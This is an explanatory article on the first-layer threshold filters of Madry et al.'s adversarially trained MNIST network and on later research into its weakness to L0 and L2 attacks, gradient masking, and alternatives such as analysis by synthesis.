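# Threshold filters in the first layer of Madry et al.'s robust MNIST network

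## 2017: the robust MNIST network and what its first layer learned

The robust MNIST network is a small image classifier that reads handwritten digits, and it still reads most of them correctly when an attacker shifts the brightness of every pixel by up to 30% of the full range. Five MIT researchers built it and described its training in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). After inspecting the network's weights, they reported in an appendix that training had turned the first layer into a set of brightness thresholds, which nobody had programmed in.

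### Digits, attacks and distances

MNIST, a standard exercise in machine learning, is a collection of 70,000 grey-scale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and shows a white digit on a black background. Most pixels are background and have a value of exactly 0. Most of the rest are at or near 1, with some grey pixels along the edges of the strokes. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, call such features "quasi-binary".

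MNIST images are close to black and white, so binarizing them changes them little. Binarization sets each pixel to 0 or 1 according to whether it lies below or above a cut-off. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that if an attacker moves each pixel of a clean digit by at most 0.3, the binarized versions of the clean and altered images differ in at most 6% of their pixels.

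An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Ordinary networks are vulnerable to such changes. Madry and colleagues trained their architecture on clean images only, and the resulting network (the undefended network, from here on) labelled 99.2% of the test digits correctly. A one-step attack that could change each pixel by at most 0.3 reduced its accuracy to 6.4%.

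Part of the reason is that small changes to many pixels add up. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, begins with filters, which are small grids of weights that slide across the picture and compute a weighted sum of the pixels underneath at each position. Suppose a filter has 25 weights of size 0.1. Turning one pixel from black to white changes the sum by 0.1, but an attacker who shifts all 25 pixels by 0.3, each in the harmful direction, changes it by 0.75.

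Any claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, meaning the set of changes open to the attacker. Researchers usually fix it by choosing a way to measure distance and a budget, ε (epsilon). Four distances matter here:

- L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel.
- L2 is the Euclidean length of the whole change.
- L1 is the sum of the absolute pixel changes.
- L0 is the number of pixels changed.

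L∞ can rank two changes to an image in the opposite order from L2, L1 and L0. If an attacker raises all 784 pixels by 0.3, the L∞ distance is 0.3, while L2 is 8.4, L1 is 235.2 and L0 is 784. If the attacker instead turns ten black pixels white, the L∞ distance is 1, the largest possible, but L2 is only about 3.2, and L1 and L0 are both 10. Madry and colleagues chose L∞ with ε = 0.3, so their threat model lets an attacker change every pixel by up to 0.3 but excludes turning the ten pixels white.

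### Training against the worst case

Write L(θ, x, y) for the loss, a number that grows as a network with weights θ does worse at giving image x its correct label y. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Madry and colleagues looked for weights that make it small at the worst point within the attacker's reach:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[W(\theta, x, y)\big], \qquad \text{where}\quad W(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

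Here 𝔼 is the average over digits and their labels, and W is the loss under the worst permitted change δ. The permitted changes, together called 𝒮, are those with no entry larger than ε = 0.3 in size. The maximum is the attacker's problem and the minimum the defender's. Earlier researchers had written down versions of the same formula, but had put a one-step attack inside it. Madry and colleagues put in a stronger one, projected gradient descent (PGD):

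$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became brighter. PGD uses only the signs of these rates, moving every pixel up or down by a fixed step η. The projection Π then returns any pixel that has moved outside the budget to its edge, and the cycle repeats. PGD with a single step of size ε is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the attack that reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 6.4%.

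Adversarial training alternates between the two problems. At each step, PGD generates new adversarial examples against the current weights, and an ordinary gradient step then updates the weights using those images instead of the clean ones. Danskin's theorem supports this method. It shows that for a smooth loss, the gradient at the worst-case image, if nonzero, gives a direction in which the whole worst-case objective falls. The theorem does not strictly apply here, since this network's loss has kinks and PGD reaches only local maxima. Madry et al. instead relied on seeing the adversarial loss fall steadily during training.

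This approach depends on PGD coming close to the true worst case. To test this, Madry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The attacks ended at many different points, but their final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima than PGD does. They acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima might exist that gradient-based attacks would miss.

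The network is small. It has two convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters, each followed by a step that keeps only the largest value in every 2 × 2 block, then a hidden layer of 1,024 units and an output for each digit. During training, the attack took 40 PGD steps of 0.01 from a random starting point, with ε = 0.3. Madry et al. began with a version that had 2 and 4 filters and 64 hidden units, and kept doubling it. The small versions had enough capacity to learn clean digits, but under PGD training they ended up giving every image the same label.

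The full-sized network did not collapse:

| Attack at ε = 0.3 | Accuracy on test digits |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| FGSM (one step) | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% |

The last line is the network's robust accuracy in the original paper, that is, the share of test images it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. Adversarial examples built on other networks and carried over did less damage, never pushing accuracy below 95.4%. (An early claim that the network also resists L2 attacks did not survive.)

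Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *mnist challenge*, then released their training code and architecture, kept the weights of one network secret, and invited others to attack it under the same limit of 0.3 per pixel. They published the secret weights in October 2017, and from November they ranked attacks that used them. Their own opening entry, PGD with 100 steps and 50 restarts, reduced the network's accuracy to 89.62%. By August 2021 the best entry had reduced it to 88.00%, and the challenge closed to submissions the following May. The further drop of less than two percentage points over nearly four years of open attack is good evidence that the L∞ robustness at ε = 0.3 is real.

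### Inside the first layer

The network is small enough to inspect by eye. In their appendix, Madry and colleagues compared the undefended network with two robust ones, the public and secret models from the challenge. The two robust networks differed only in their random starting weights.

Of the 32 filters in the first layer, both robust networks used three. In each of those three, a single weight was non-zero. Such a filter no longer adds anything up: it copies the image and multiplies it by a constant, α. The layer then subtracts another constant, β (the bias), and applies a ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers by zero. The output for a pixel of brightness x is

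$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x - \beta) = \max(0,\ \alpha x - \beta)$$

This is a threshold filter. It gives zero for every pixel darker than β/α.

With α = 1 and β = 0.4, a black background pixel gives ReLU(0 − 0.4) = 0. An attacker with ε = 0.3 can raise the pixel to 0.3, and the output is then ReLU(0.3 − 0.4), which is still 0. The same is true of every other black background pixel. But the attacker can raise a dark grey pixel from 0.2 to 0.5, which raises the output from 0 to 0.1.

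The general condition follows in two steps. The output is zero exactly when αx ≤ β, that is, when x ≤ β/α. The attacker can raise x by at most ε, so the output stays at zero under every permitted change if

$$x + \varepsilon \le \beta/\alpha$$

The appendix gives a slightly different rule, that these filters are immune to changes on pixels with value less than β − ε. This is correct only when α = 1, and in the actual network it isn't. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found that the secret model's three filters have thresholds of about 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7, with α of about 0.6, 1.34 and 0.86. The first filter therefore computes ReLU(0.6(x − 0.3)), so β = 0.18. With ε = 0.3, the appendix's rule would make only pixels below 0.18 − 0.3 = −0.12 safe, and no pixel has a negative value. But the filter's threshold is β/α = 0.3, so a black pixel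 raised by 0.3 still gives an output of zero.

This layer's effect on its input is only loosely binarization, although people often describe it that way. To show the difference, the table compares the same three filters with true binarization for four pixel values: black, black raised by 0.3, white lowered by 0.3, and white.

| Pixel value | 0.6(x − 0.3) | 1.34(x − 0.3) | 0.86(x − 0.7) | Binarized at 0.5 |
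|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.26 | 1 |

Like binarization, the filters set dark pixels to zero, but they don't set bright pixels to a single value. Above its threshold, a ReLU's output rises linearly with pixel brightness, so an attacker who dims a white pixel by 0.3 cuts the output of the first two filters by 43% and switches the third one off. Later layers have to account for these changes. The filters also produce three copies of the image, whereas binarization would produce one. In the secret model, two of the three copies share a threshold and differ only in scale.

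The learned thresholds are 0.3 and 0.7, which equal ε and 1 − ε. An attack within the budget can move a black pixel to any value from 0 to 0.3 and a white pixel to any value from 0.7 to 1, so the thresholds mark the two edges of the gap between these ranges.

Tramèr and Boneh also correct the description of the other 29 filters, whose weights are very small but not exactly zero. Only these filters respond to dark pixels. Once a pixel's value passes 0.3, the filters with large weights produce much larger outputs.

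Two networks that differ only in their random seed are weak evidence that the pattern is general, but other groups have since found it in networks they trained themselves. Tramèr and Boneh saw threshold filters in their own L∞-trained copy of the architecture. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini et al., 2019) also reports them, in a network with 32 first-layer filters of 5 × 5 weights. Many of these filters, rather than just three, had kept only one non-zero weight, so the count seems to depend on the training run.

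The changes in the later layers of the original networks are less dramatic. The second layer's weights are fairly sparse and spread over a much wider range than in the undefended network. The first layer passes on only three channels of any size, so only the weights connected to those three matter, as Madry and colleagues confirmed. The output layer's weights look much the same in all three networks, but the biases differ. A bias here is a constant that the network adds to a digit's score regardless of the image. Both robust networks had strongly uneven biases, in very similar patterns. Madry and colleagues suggest that some digits are easier to attack than others, and that training made the network less likely to predict them. They call this plausible and do not test it.

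The inspection shows what the weights are, but not how much of the robustness comes from the thresholds. Madry et al. also tried to build these features in by hand, without adversarial training, and failed completely.

### Past ε = 0.3

When Madry and colleagues attacked the finished network with a range of budgets, its accuracy held up to 0.3 and dropped sharply just beyond. This would be expected if the thresholds provide much of the defence, because the defence should then fail soon after the budget exceeds them.

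The Madry group later suggested a potential reason, which is that training had tuned the thresholds to the exact ε it used. The arithmetic is consistent with this. At ε = 0.35 an attacker can raise a black pixel to 0.35, and the strongest filter of the secret model then outputs 1.34 × 0.05 ≈ 0.07 instead of zero. This output is small, but the attacker can produce it at every background pixel at once, and the second layer has had no training on such signals. However, the explanation was fitted to a curve, and an experiment that shifted the thresholds and left the rest of the network unchanged would be a better test.

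Black and white pixels stay distinguishable until ε reaches 0.5, when the attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey and no classifier can do better than guess. The fall in accuracy at 0.3 is therefore not inherent in the images, and one might expect training at a larger ε to simply raise the thresholds.

In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) retrained the network at budgets from 0.1 to 1.0 and attacked each version with the same PGD adversary used to train it. Accuracy under attack was 95.53% at ε = 0.1, 92.65% at 0.2 and 91.14% at 0.3. At 0.4, accuracy was 11.35% both under attack and on clean images, which is chance level for ten digits. A network that gives every image the same answer would score the same with and without an attack, and it would score exactly 11.35% if that answer were 1, the digit shown in 1,135 of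 the 10,000 test images. The Madry group had seen the same collapse in networks that were too small. Sharma and Chen concluded that 0.3 is the largest budget at which this network can be trained.

That conclusion was too strong. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) also found that training a similar network from random weights failed above roughly ε = 0.35, and that other architectures, optimizers and learning rates did not help much. But when they took a network already trained at ε = 0.3 and trained it for five more epochs (passes through the data) at ε = 0.4, its accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.4 rose from 15% to 90%. Raising ε gradually from zero also worked, reaching 91%, but starting from the weights of an undefended network did not.

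Liu and colleagues found much the same in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020). They trained LeNet, another small convolutional network, at a target of ε = 0.4, and got good results by gradually increasing ε early in training. When they kept ε fixed at 0.4 and warmed up the learning rate instead, training sometimes failed to converge.

So the barrier at 0.3 is related to how training starts, and the threshold filters may explain why. A network that already blocks everything below 0.3 only has to move its cut-offs a little, but if the weights are random, an attacker can overwhelm all the filters before any cut-off has formed. Shaeiri and colleagues offer a geometric account that is compatible with this. Along the straight line from the random starting weights to the final ones, the loss curve is convex when ε is small but loses its convexity as ε grows. When they started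 from the ε = 0.3 network instead, the curve was close to convex again.

However, their figures of 90% and 91% come from PGD alone, and their own experiments gave a reason for caution. Training also appeared to succeed at ε of 0.5 and above, where success is impossible, so the attack used in training must have missed adversarial examples.

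## 2017 to 2019: attacks that change fewer pixels by more

Madry and colleagues trained the robust MNIST network against attacks that change each pixel by at most 0.3, so an attack that changes even one pixel by more falls outside their threat model. Robustness in L∞ implies very little about such attacks. The L2 length of a change is never smaller than its largest single pixel change, so every change with an L2 length of up to 0.3 stays within the L∞ budget, but longer changes may exceed it. Attacks measured in other distances therefore can't refute the L∞ result, but they can show how far the robustness extends.

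### Examples carried over from undefended networks

Sharma and Chen tried this in October 2017 with the elastic-net attack (EAD). It starts from an image x₀, picks a wrong label t, and looks for a nearby image x that minimizes

$$c\,f(x,t) + \beta\|x-x_0\|_1 + \|x-x_0\|_2^2, \qquad f(x,t)=\max\Big(\max_{j\neq t} Z_j(x) - Z_t(x),\ -\kappa\Big)$$

Here Z_j is the network's score for digit j. The function f falls as the score for t rises relative to the others, and it stops falling once t leads by κ, the "confidence" of the attack. The constant c sets the weight given to fooling the network relative to keeping the change small.

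The squared L2 distance term penalises large changes to single pixels heavily and tiny changes hardly at all, so it tends to spread the attack over many pixels. The L1 distance term penalises every unit of change equally, however small the change, so the attack drops tiny changes that barely help. With β = 0, L2 is the only distance term, and EAD becomes an older attack by Carlini and Wagner. Sharma and Chen had the most success with β = 0.01, the largest value they tried.

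They did not run the attack on the robust network. They built examples that fooled three undefended networks of the same architecture, then gave those examples to the robust one. This avoids any difficulty with the robust network's own gradients. The results below are for 1,000 random test images, with any wrong label counting as a success:

| Attack | Success | Mean L1 | Mean L2 | Mean L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
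| EAD, κ = 10 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.64 | 0.80 |
| EAD, κ = 30 | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.19 | 0.97 |
| EAD, κ = 50 | 99.6% | 57.7 | 5.84 | 1.00 |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 30 | 71.3% | 51.0 | 3.70 | 0.76 |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 50 | 99.1% | 78.7 | 5.60 | 0.94 |
| PGD, ε = 0.8 | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.27 | 0.80 |

The averages also give a rough minimum for the number of pixels each attack changed. For any change, L1 is at most √L0 × L2, so the number of changed pixels, L0, is at least (L1/L2)². This is about 67 pixels for EAD at κ = 30 and about 416 for PGD.

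The comparison with PGD is weaker evidence than it appears. Sharma and Chen reported PGD at the budget where its success rate peaked, which may not be the smallest budget that works well. That budget, 0.8, is well above 0.5, the budget at which no classifier can beat guessing. They also noticed that large PGD budgets seemed to turn a 1 into a 3. The EAD images are better evidence because they fooled the robust network while keeping the digit readable. Most of that success does not depend on the L1 term, since the Carlini–Wagner attack did nearly as well at κ = 50.

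The experiment does not establish the smallest change that can fool the robust network. An example has to fool the undefended networks by a wide margin to transfer to the robust one, so the change is larger than it needs to be. The average distances also cover only the successful examples. Because the attack is constructed to fool the undefended networks, the results can't show whether the robust network is easier or harder to fool than they are.

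### Looking for the smallest change

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) tried to measure that minimum in *Robust Perception through Analysis by Synthesis*. They ran many attacks on each classifier and kept the smallest successful change for each test image. From these they computed the median adversarial distance, the size of change at which half the test images are misclassified. Images the classifier already got wrong counted as 0, and images that none of the attacks worked on counted as infinity. They also computed robust accuracy at fixed budgets of 1.5 in L2 and 12 pixels in L0. An L2 budget of 1.5 allows an attack to turn two black pixels white (√2 ≈ 1.41) or to shift all 784 pixels by about 0.05.

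Every such distance is an upper bound, since a better attack might find a smaller one. Schott and colleagues therefore used several kinds of attack. Some followed the network's gradients, and others estimated the gradients by changing the input slightly and measuring how the scores changed. Another kind reused adversarial examples made for an undefended network. The remaining attacks were decision-based, meaning that they used only the label the classifier predicted. Two of these mattered most for the robust network.

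The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published in 2018, measures distance in L2. It starts far from the original image, with an image that the classifier already labels differently, such as random noise. At each step it tries a small random move that keeps roughly the same distance from the original, then a small move towards the original. It keeps the new image if the label is still wrong and discards it otherwise. Over many steps the image moves along the boundary between the two labels and gets closer to the original.

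Schott and colleagues designed the Pointwise Attack to minimize L0. It first adds black and white pixels ("salt-and-pepper" noise) to the digit until the classifier gets it wrong. Most of those pixels are unnecessary, so the attack goes through them one at a time and restores each to its original value if the image stays misclassified. It stops when restoring any remaining pixel would bring back the correct label. The attack restarts several times because a different starting pattern might lead to a smaller set of changed pixels.

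### L2: a small advantage that most attacks missed

In L2 the choice of attack made an enormous difference. The table gives accuracy at a budget of 1.5:

| L2 attack | Undefended network | Robust MNIST network |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 96% | 96% |
| Transferred examples | 14% | 94% |
| One gradient step | 48% | 96% |
| PGD in L2 | 13% | 88% |
| PGD in L2, estimated gradients | 37% | 88% |
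| Boundary Attack | 21% | 37% |
| Smallest change from any attack | 8% | 35% |

Madry and colleagues had estimated the robust network's median L2 distance at more than 5, which suggested that the network resisted L2 changes very well. The Boundary Attack lowered that estimate to 1.4. On the undefended network, the Boundary Attack did slightly worse than PGD, so it isn't simply a stronger attack. PGD missed the robust network's weakness because the threshold filters leave few useful gradients for PGD to follow.

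With all attacks combined, the robust network was still somewhat better in L2 than the undefended one, with a median of 1.4 against 1.1. The images that fooled it had clearly visible changes, but mostly ones that made no sense to a human viewer. For comparison, Schott and colleagues also tested a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image. It did a little better than the robust network:

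| Classifier | L2 median | Accuracy at L2 = 1.5 | L0 median | Accuracy at 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 1.1 | 8% | 9 pixels | 19% |
| Network with binarized input | 0.9 | 3% | 11 pixels | 38% |
| Nearest neighbour | 1.5 | 53% | 10 pixels | 34% |
| Robust MNIST network | 1.4 | 35% | 4 pixels | 0% |

### L0: worse than no defence

The robust network was the least robust of the models compared in L0. Changing four pixels, about 0.5% of the image, fooled it on half the test digits, and changing twelve fooled it on all of them. Undirected noise also fooled it more easily than the undefended network. When Schott and colleagues added salt-and-pepper noise and did not clean it up afterwards, the median number of changed pixels needed was 13.5 for the robust network and 44 for the undefended one.

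The gap between 4 and 9 pixels could be a fault of the Pointwise Attack, which might work poorly on undefended networks. Levine and Feizi (2019) provide a partial check in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*. They point out that the median of 9 pixels is close to the mean of 8.5 reported for Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, which, unlike the Pointwise Attack, uses gradients. A median and a mean are not quite comparable, but two very different attacks gave figures of similar size.

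Another weakness of the comparison is that Schott and colleagues' undefended network differed from Madry et al.'s network in architecture as well as training. It had four convolutional layers and a different activation function, so some of the gap might come from the design.

Results from a separately trained network make this less likely to be the full explanation. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini and colleagues report that their L∞-trained network kept 90.3% accuracy under L∞ PGD but only 18.2% under the Boundary Attack. In one test with the Pointwise Attack, its accuracy fell to 5.3%, while their networks trained against L2 and L1 changes kept 83.3% and 89.1%. The weakness therefore isn't peculiar to one set of released weights, and it seems to depend on the distance measure used in training.

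Schott and colleagues changed how they described the finding between the preprint and the final version. The preprint's abstract did not mention it and said only that "the most successful defenses" were far from human robustness. The body of the preprint said that the Madry defence "overfits" the L∞ metric. The final version appeared at the ICLR conference in 2019 as *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*. Its abstract states that the defence "has lower L0 robustness than undefended networks" and is still highly susceptible in L2. This description fits the results better than "overfits", which might suggest that the training did not help at all in L2, where it seems to have helped a little, and which does not convey that the training reduced L0 robustness.

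### Do the thresholds cause the L0 weakness?

Schott and colleagues measured distances but did not examine the first-layer filters. Others connected the L0 weakness to the thresholds.

The connection is plausible because a black pixel that an attacker turns fully white passes all three of the secret model's threshold filters and produces the same outputs as a white pixel in a real stroke. The thresholds therefore give no protection against this kind of change. But a lack of protection would only make the robust network as weak as an undefended one, so it doesn't explain why the robust network was weaker.

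Binarization alone doesn't seem to create the robust network's L0 weakness, since the network with binarized input withstood L0 attacks better than the undefended network. Its L0 median was 11 pixels against 9, and its accuracy at 12 pixels was 38% against 19%. These two networks differed only in the binarization and the resulting weights, so this comparison is cleaner than the one with the robust network. An earlier round of the same tests, with a budget of 2% of the pixels, gave the same order, with medians of roughly 15 pixels for the binarized network, 11 for the undefended one and 6 for the robust one.

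Binarization did reduce robustness in L2, lowering the median from 1.1 to 0.9, because an attacker no longer has to turn a black pixel white. Moving it to the cut-off at 0.5 has the same effect on the network, and a grey pixel at the edge of a stroke may need only a small change. Schott and colleagues used this by moving each altered pixel back to the cut-off after the attack had finished. Smaller changes don't reduce the L0 distance, which counts each changed pixel as one however far it moves.

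Threshold filters are not the same as binarization, so the comparison doesn't rule out that they make the network more vulnerable to these attacks. For example, the robust network's first layer passes on single pixels where an ordinary filter would blend 25, which may give one false pixel more influence. Also, no black pixel could be brightened enough to pass the thresholds during training, so the later layers were never trained to discount false bright pixels. Both suggestions are conjectures, and the experiments of Schott and colleagues can't separate them from other effects of L∞ training.

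### Analysis by synthesis

The same researchers proposed an alternative, which they called analysis by synthesis (ABS). Instead of one network that separates ten digits, ABS has ten generative models, one for each digit. Each is a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learns to compress images into a short code (eight numbers here) and to draw them again from the code. To classify an image, ABS asks how well each digit's model can redraw it. Leaving out some fine-tuning, the score for digit y is

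$$\ell_y(x) = \max_z\left[-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|G_y(z)-x\|_2^2 - D(z)\right] + C$$

where G_y(z) is the image that the model for y draws from code z, D(z) is a penalty for unusual codes, and σ and C are constants. The digit with the highest score wins.

The formula suggests why a few altered pixels do limited damage. Suppose an attacker changes pixel i by δ, and the best drawings stay the same. The squared error of every digit's drawing then contains the same extra term, δ², which cancels when ABS compares two digits. The gap between the errors for the true digit y and a rival c shifts by only

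$$2\delta\,(G_{c,i} - G_{y,i})$$

where G_{c,i} and G_{y,i} are the values that the two drawings give to that pixel. A stray white dot in a corner, where both drawings are black, changes almost nothing.

In L2, ABS had a median distance of 2.3 and kept 80% accuracy at a budget of 1.5, the best of all the classifiers tested. In L0, the preprint gave a median of 22 pixels and 78% accuracy at 12 pixels. In L∞, its accuracy at ε = 0.3 was only 8%. A second version, Binary ABS, binarized the image first. This raised the L∞ accuracy to 77% and the L0 median to 36 pixels, but lowered the L2 accuracy to 39%. Binarization again hurt in L2 and not in L0, this time with identical weights.

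Each ABS prediction involves a search for the best codes. An attacker can't easily compute gradients through that search, which made ABS hard to attack regardless of how robust it was. Schott and colleagues acknowledged that this might give ABS an unfair advantage. They wrote an attack for ABS that moves the image towards the best drawing of a different digit, and released the model for others to test.

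Others did find it weaker. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, attacked both versions with a random search over sets of pixels, using 10,000 queries and five restarts on 100 test images. At 12 pixels, the search reduced accuracy to 45% for ABS and 49% for Binary ABS, compared with the published 69% and 77% under the Pointwise Attack. Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks*, ran the same random search on ABS and also got 45%. That is still well above the robust MNIST network's 0%, even though the 0% came from the weaker Pointwise Attack. The undefended network's 19% also came from the Pointwise Attack, and might fall too under the random search.

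Beliaev and colleagues then let the changed pixels go outside the normal brightness range. ABS's accuracy dropped to 0%, and its median distance fell to one pixel. This can happen because δ in the expression for the gap is no longer limited to 1, so one pixel can shift the comparison by any amount. An undefended network also had a median of one pixel under these rules. No valid image contains such pixels, and clipping the input would undo the attack, so this one matters less than the 45% result.

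In a different test, Jacobsen and colleagues checked whether ABS changes its label when it should. They altered digits within an L∞ budget so that people would see a different digit, and succeeded for 21% of the images. Both versions of ABS gave the old label to every one of these, as did nearly all the other classifiers in the test. Their stability under small changes was a fault here because the changes altered which digit the image showed.

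ABS also needs a lot of computation. According to Croce and colleagues, each prediction takes 50 steps of gradient descent, repeated 1,000 times, while an ordinary network needs a single pass. Schott and colleagues acknowledged that using one model per class would not scale well to more classes or more complex images.

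## 2019 onwards: how thresholds hide the weakness from gradient attacks

In their original paper, Madry and colleagues tested the robust MNIST network with PGD and reported "quite good accuracy" against L2 changes as large as 4.5. They remarked that changes of this size, enough to turn 20 black pixels white, could confuse even a human. The Boundary Attack, which unlike PGD uses no gradients, later fooled the network on half the test images with changes of about 1.4.

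PGD had worked well on the same network in L∞ but failed in L2. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh proposed an explanation based on the threshold filters.

### Why black pixels give no signal

Each threshold filter looks at one pixel at a time, so the chain rule gives the gradient that PGD follows at that pixel as

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = \sum_k \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k}\cdot\frac{dz_k}{dx}, \qquad z_k = \mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha_k(x - t_k))$$

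where x is the pixel's brightness, z_k is the output of filter k and t_k is its threshold. Above the threshold, the slope dz_k/dx is α_k. Below it, both the output and the slope are zero. The later layers may react strongly to z_k, but that reaction is multiplied by zero and disappears from the gradient. Researchers call this gradient masking: adversarial examples exist nearby, but the gradients are useless for finding them.

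With a threshold of 0.3 and an L2 budget of 1.5, an attacker can turn two black pixels white or raise nine black pixels to 0.5, since √(9 × 0.5²) = 1.5. The strongest filter in the secret model would then output 0.94 for each white pixel or 0.27 for each pixel at 0.5. But while a pixel's brightness is 0, the filter contributes nothing to its gradient.

Spreading the budget evenly over all 784 pixels does not help, because it raises each by only 0.05 and activates no filters. Raising 25 black pixels to exactly 0.3 uses the whole budget, so at most 24 can cross the threshold, and the gradient does not indicate which 24 to choose. Even a budget of 4.5, spread evenly, raises each pixel by only 0.16, which is consistent with PGD's failure at that budget.

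An L0 attacker may set any pixel to 1, but choosing the pixels is again difficult. There are about 15.6 billion ways to pick four pixels out of 784, and the attacker cannot use the gradient to rank them.

In the real network, the 29 filters with tiny weights keep the gradient at a black pixel from being exactly zero. But the gradient reflects only these weak filters, not the strong ones that would switch on at 0.3.

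### Why PGD still works in L∞

With ε = 0.3, an L∞ attacker cannot switch on a threshold filter at a black pixel, and the gradient through these filters is correctly zero there. At a white pixel, the filters with a threshold of 0.3 stay on, and the filter with a threshold of 0.7 reaches zero only if the attacker uses the full budget. Except at the few grey pixels, no strong filter switches on or off within the budget. The loss is therefore smooth, though rather flat, and PGD can follow its gradient.

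Tramèr and Boneh tested whether gradients were also misleading for L∞ attacks, using their own L∞-trained network, which had also learned threshold filters. At ε = 0.3, PGD reduced its accuracy to 91.1%, while Boundary Attack++, a decision-based attack that doesn't use the network's gradients, reduced it only to 98.5%. If the gradients had been misleading, Boundary Attack++ should have reduced accuracy more than PGD did.

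This also counts against the 2018 explanation by Li, Chen and colleagues that gradient attacks struggle because adversarial training makes the gradients much smaller. Tramèr and Boneh object that small gradients would be a problem in L∞ too. Small gradients are unlikely to be an obstacle in any case, since L∞ PGD uses only the signs of the gradient and L2 PGD usually rescales it to a fixed length.

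Decision-based attacks avoid the flat region because they start beyond it, from an image that the network already misclassifies. Many of that image's pixels are already past the thresholds, so the attacks only have to find which ones can return to their original values while the image stays misclassified.

### Comparing attacks with and without gradients

Tramèr and Boneh trained networks with Madry et al.'s architecture against different distances and attacked each with several methods. For L1 they designed SLIDE, a gradient attack that changes all the pixels with the largest gradients at once. The standard L1 version of PGD is slower because it changes only one pixel per step. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test images at budgets of 10 in L1 and 2 in L2. "Average" and "worst case" are two ways of training against L∞, L1 and L2 together. "Average" uses the adversarial examples from all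 three attacks, while "worst case" uses only the most damaging of the three for each image.

| Trained against | L1: SLIDE (gradients) | L1: Pointwise (none) | L2: PGD (gradients) | L2: Boundary (none) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.0% | 72.1% | 11.0% | 31.0% |
| L∞ | 66.9% | 15.0% | 78.1% | 14.0% |
| L1 | 78.6% | 91.6% | 53.0% | 69.7% |
| L2 | 70.4% | 89.7% | 74.7% | 81.7% |
| All three, average | 66.3% | 68.6% | 77.7% | 64.6% |
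| All three, worst case | 72.1% | 69.6% | 75.7% | 59.7% |

Gradient attacks normally do more damage than gradient-free attacks because they use more information. This was true for the undefended network and for the networks trained against L1 or L2 alone. On the L∞-trained network, however, gradient-free attacks did more damage, by 52 percentage points in L1 and 64 in L2.

Tramèr and Boneh also plotted the loss around two test images, with one axis along the change found by PGD and the other along the change found by a gradient-free attack. The loss rose in sharp steps, as expected from their explanation, and the gradient-free attack succeeded in a direction that PGD had not explored. Two images are a small sample, but the plots illustrate the mechanism directly.

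Combining all the attacks for each distance gives the following accuracies:

| Trained against | L∞ = 0.3 | L1 = 10 | L2 = 2 | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| L∞ | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| L1 | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| All three, average | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 49.9% |
| All three, worst case | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

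Networks trained against L1 or L2 alone stayed robust under every attack tried in that distance, but had almost no robustness in L∞. Networks trained against all three distances learned thresholds that resisted the L∞ attacks but partly masked the gradients for L1 and L2. These networks kept only about half their accuracy when the attacker could choose any of the three distances.

Gradient masking can therefore affect training as well as testing. Against L2 PGD, the L∞-trained network scored 78.1%, higher than the 74.7% of the network trained on L2 PGD attacks. The L2-trained network could have lowered its training loss further by learning thresholds, but it would then have been much less robust. Tramèr and Boneh observe that training instead reached a solution with a higher loss that happened to generalize much better. They suggest training on attacks that use no gradients, or extending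 methods that prove robustness, but expect both to require a lot of computation.

### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Masking explains why PGD failed to find the weakness, but not why the weakness exists. Tramèr and Boneh prove that in a simple artificial task no classifier can resist both L∞ and L1 attacks. Each input has one strong feature, which usually equals the label (+1 or −1), and many weak features, which correlate only slightly with the label. A small L∞ change can reverse the correlation for all the weak features, and an L1 change of size 2 can flip the strong one.

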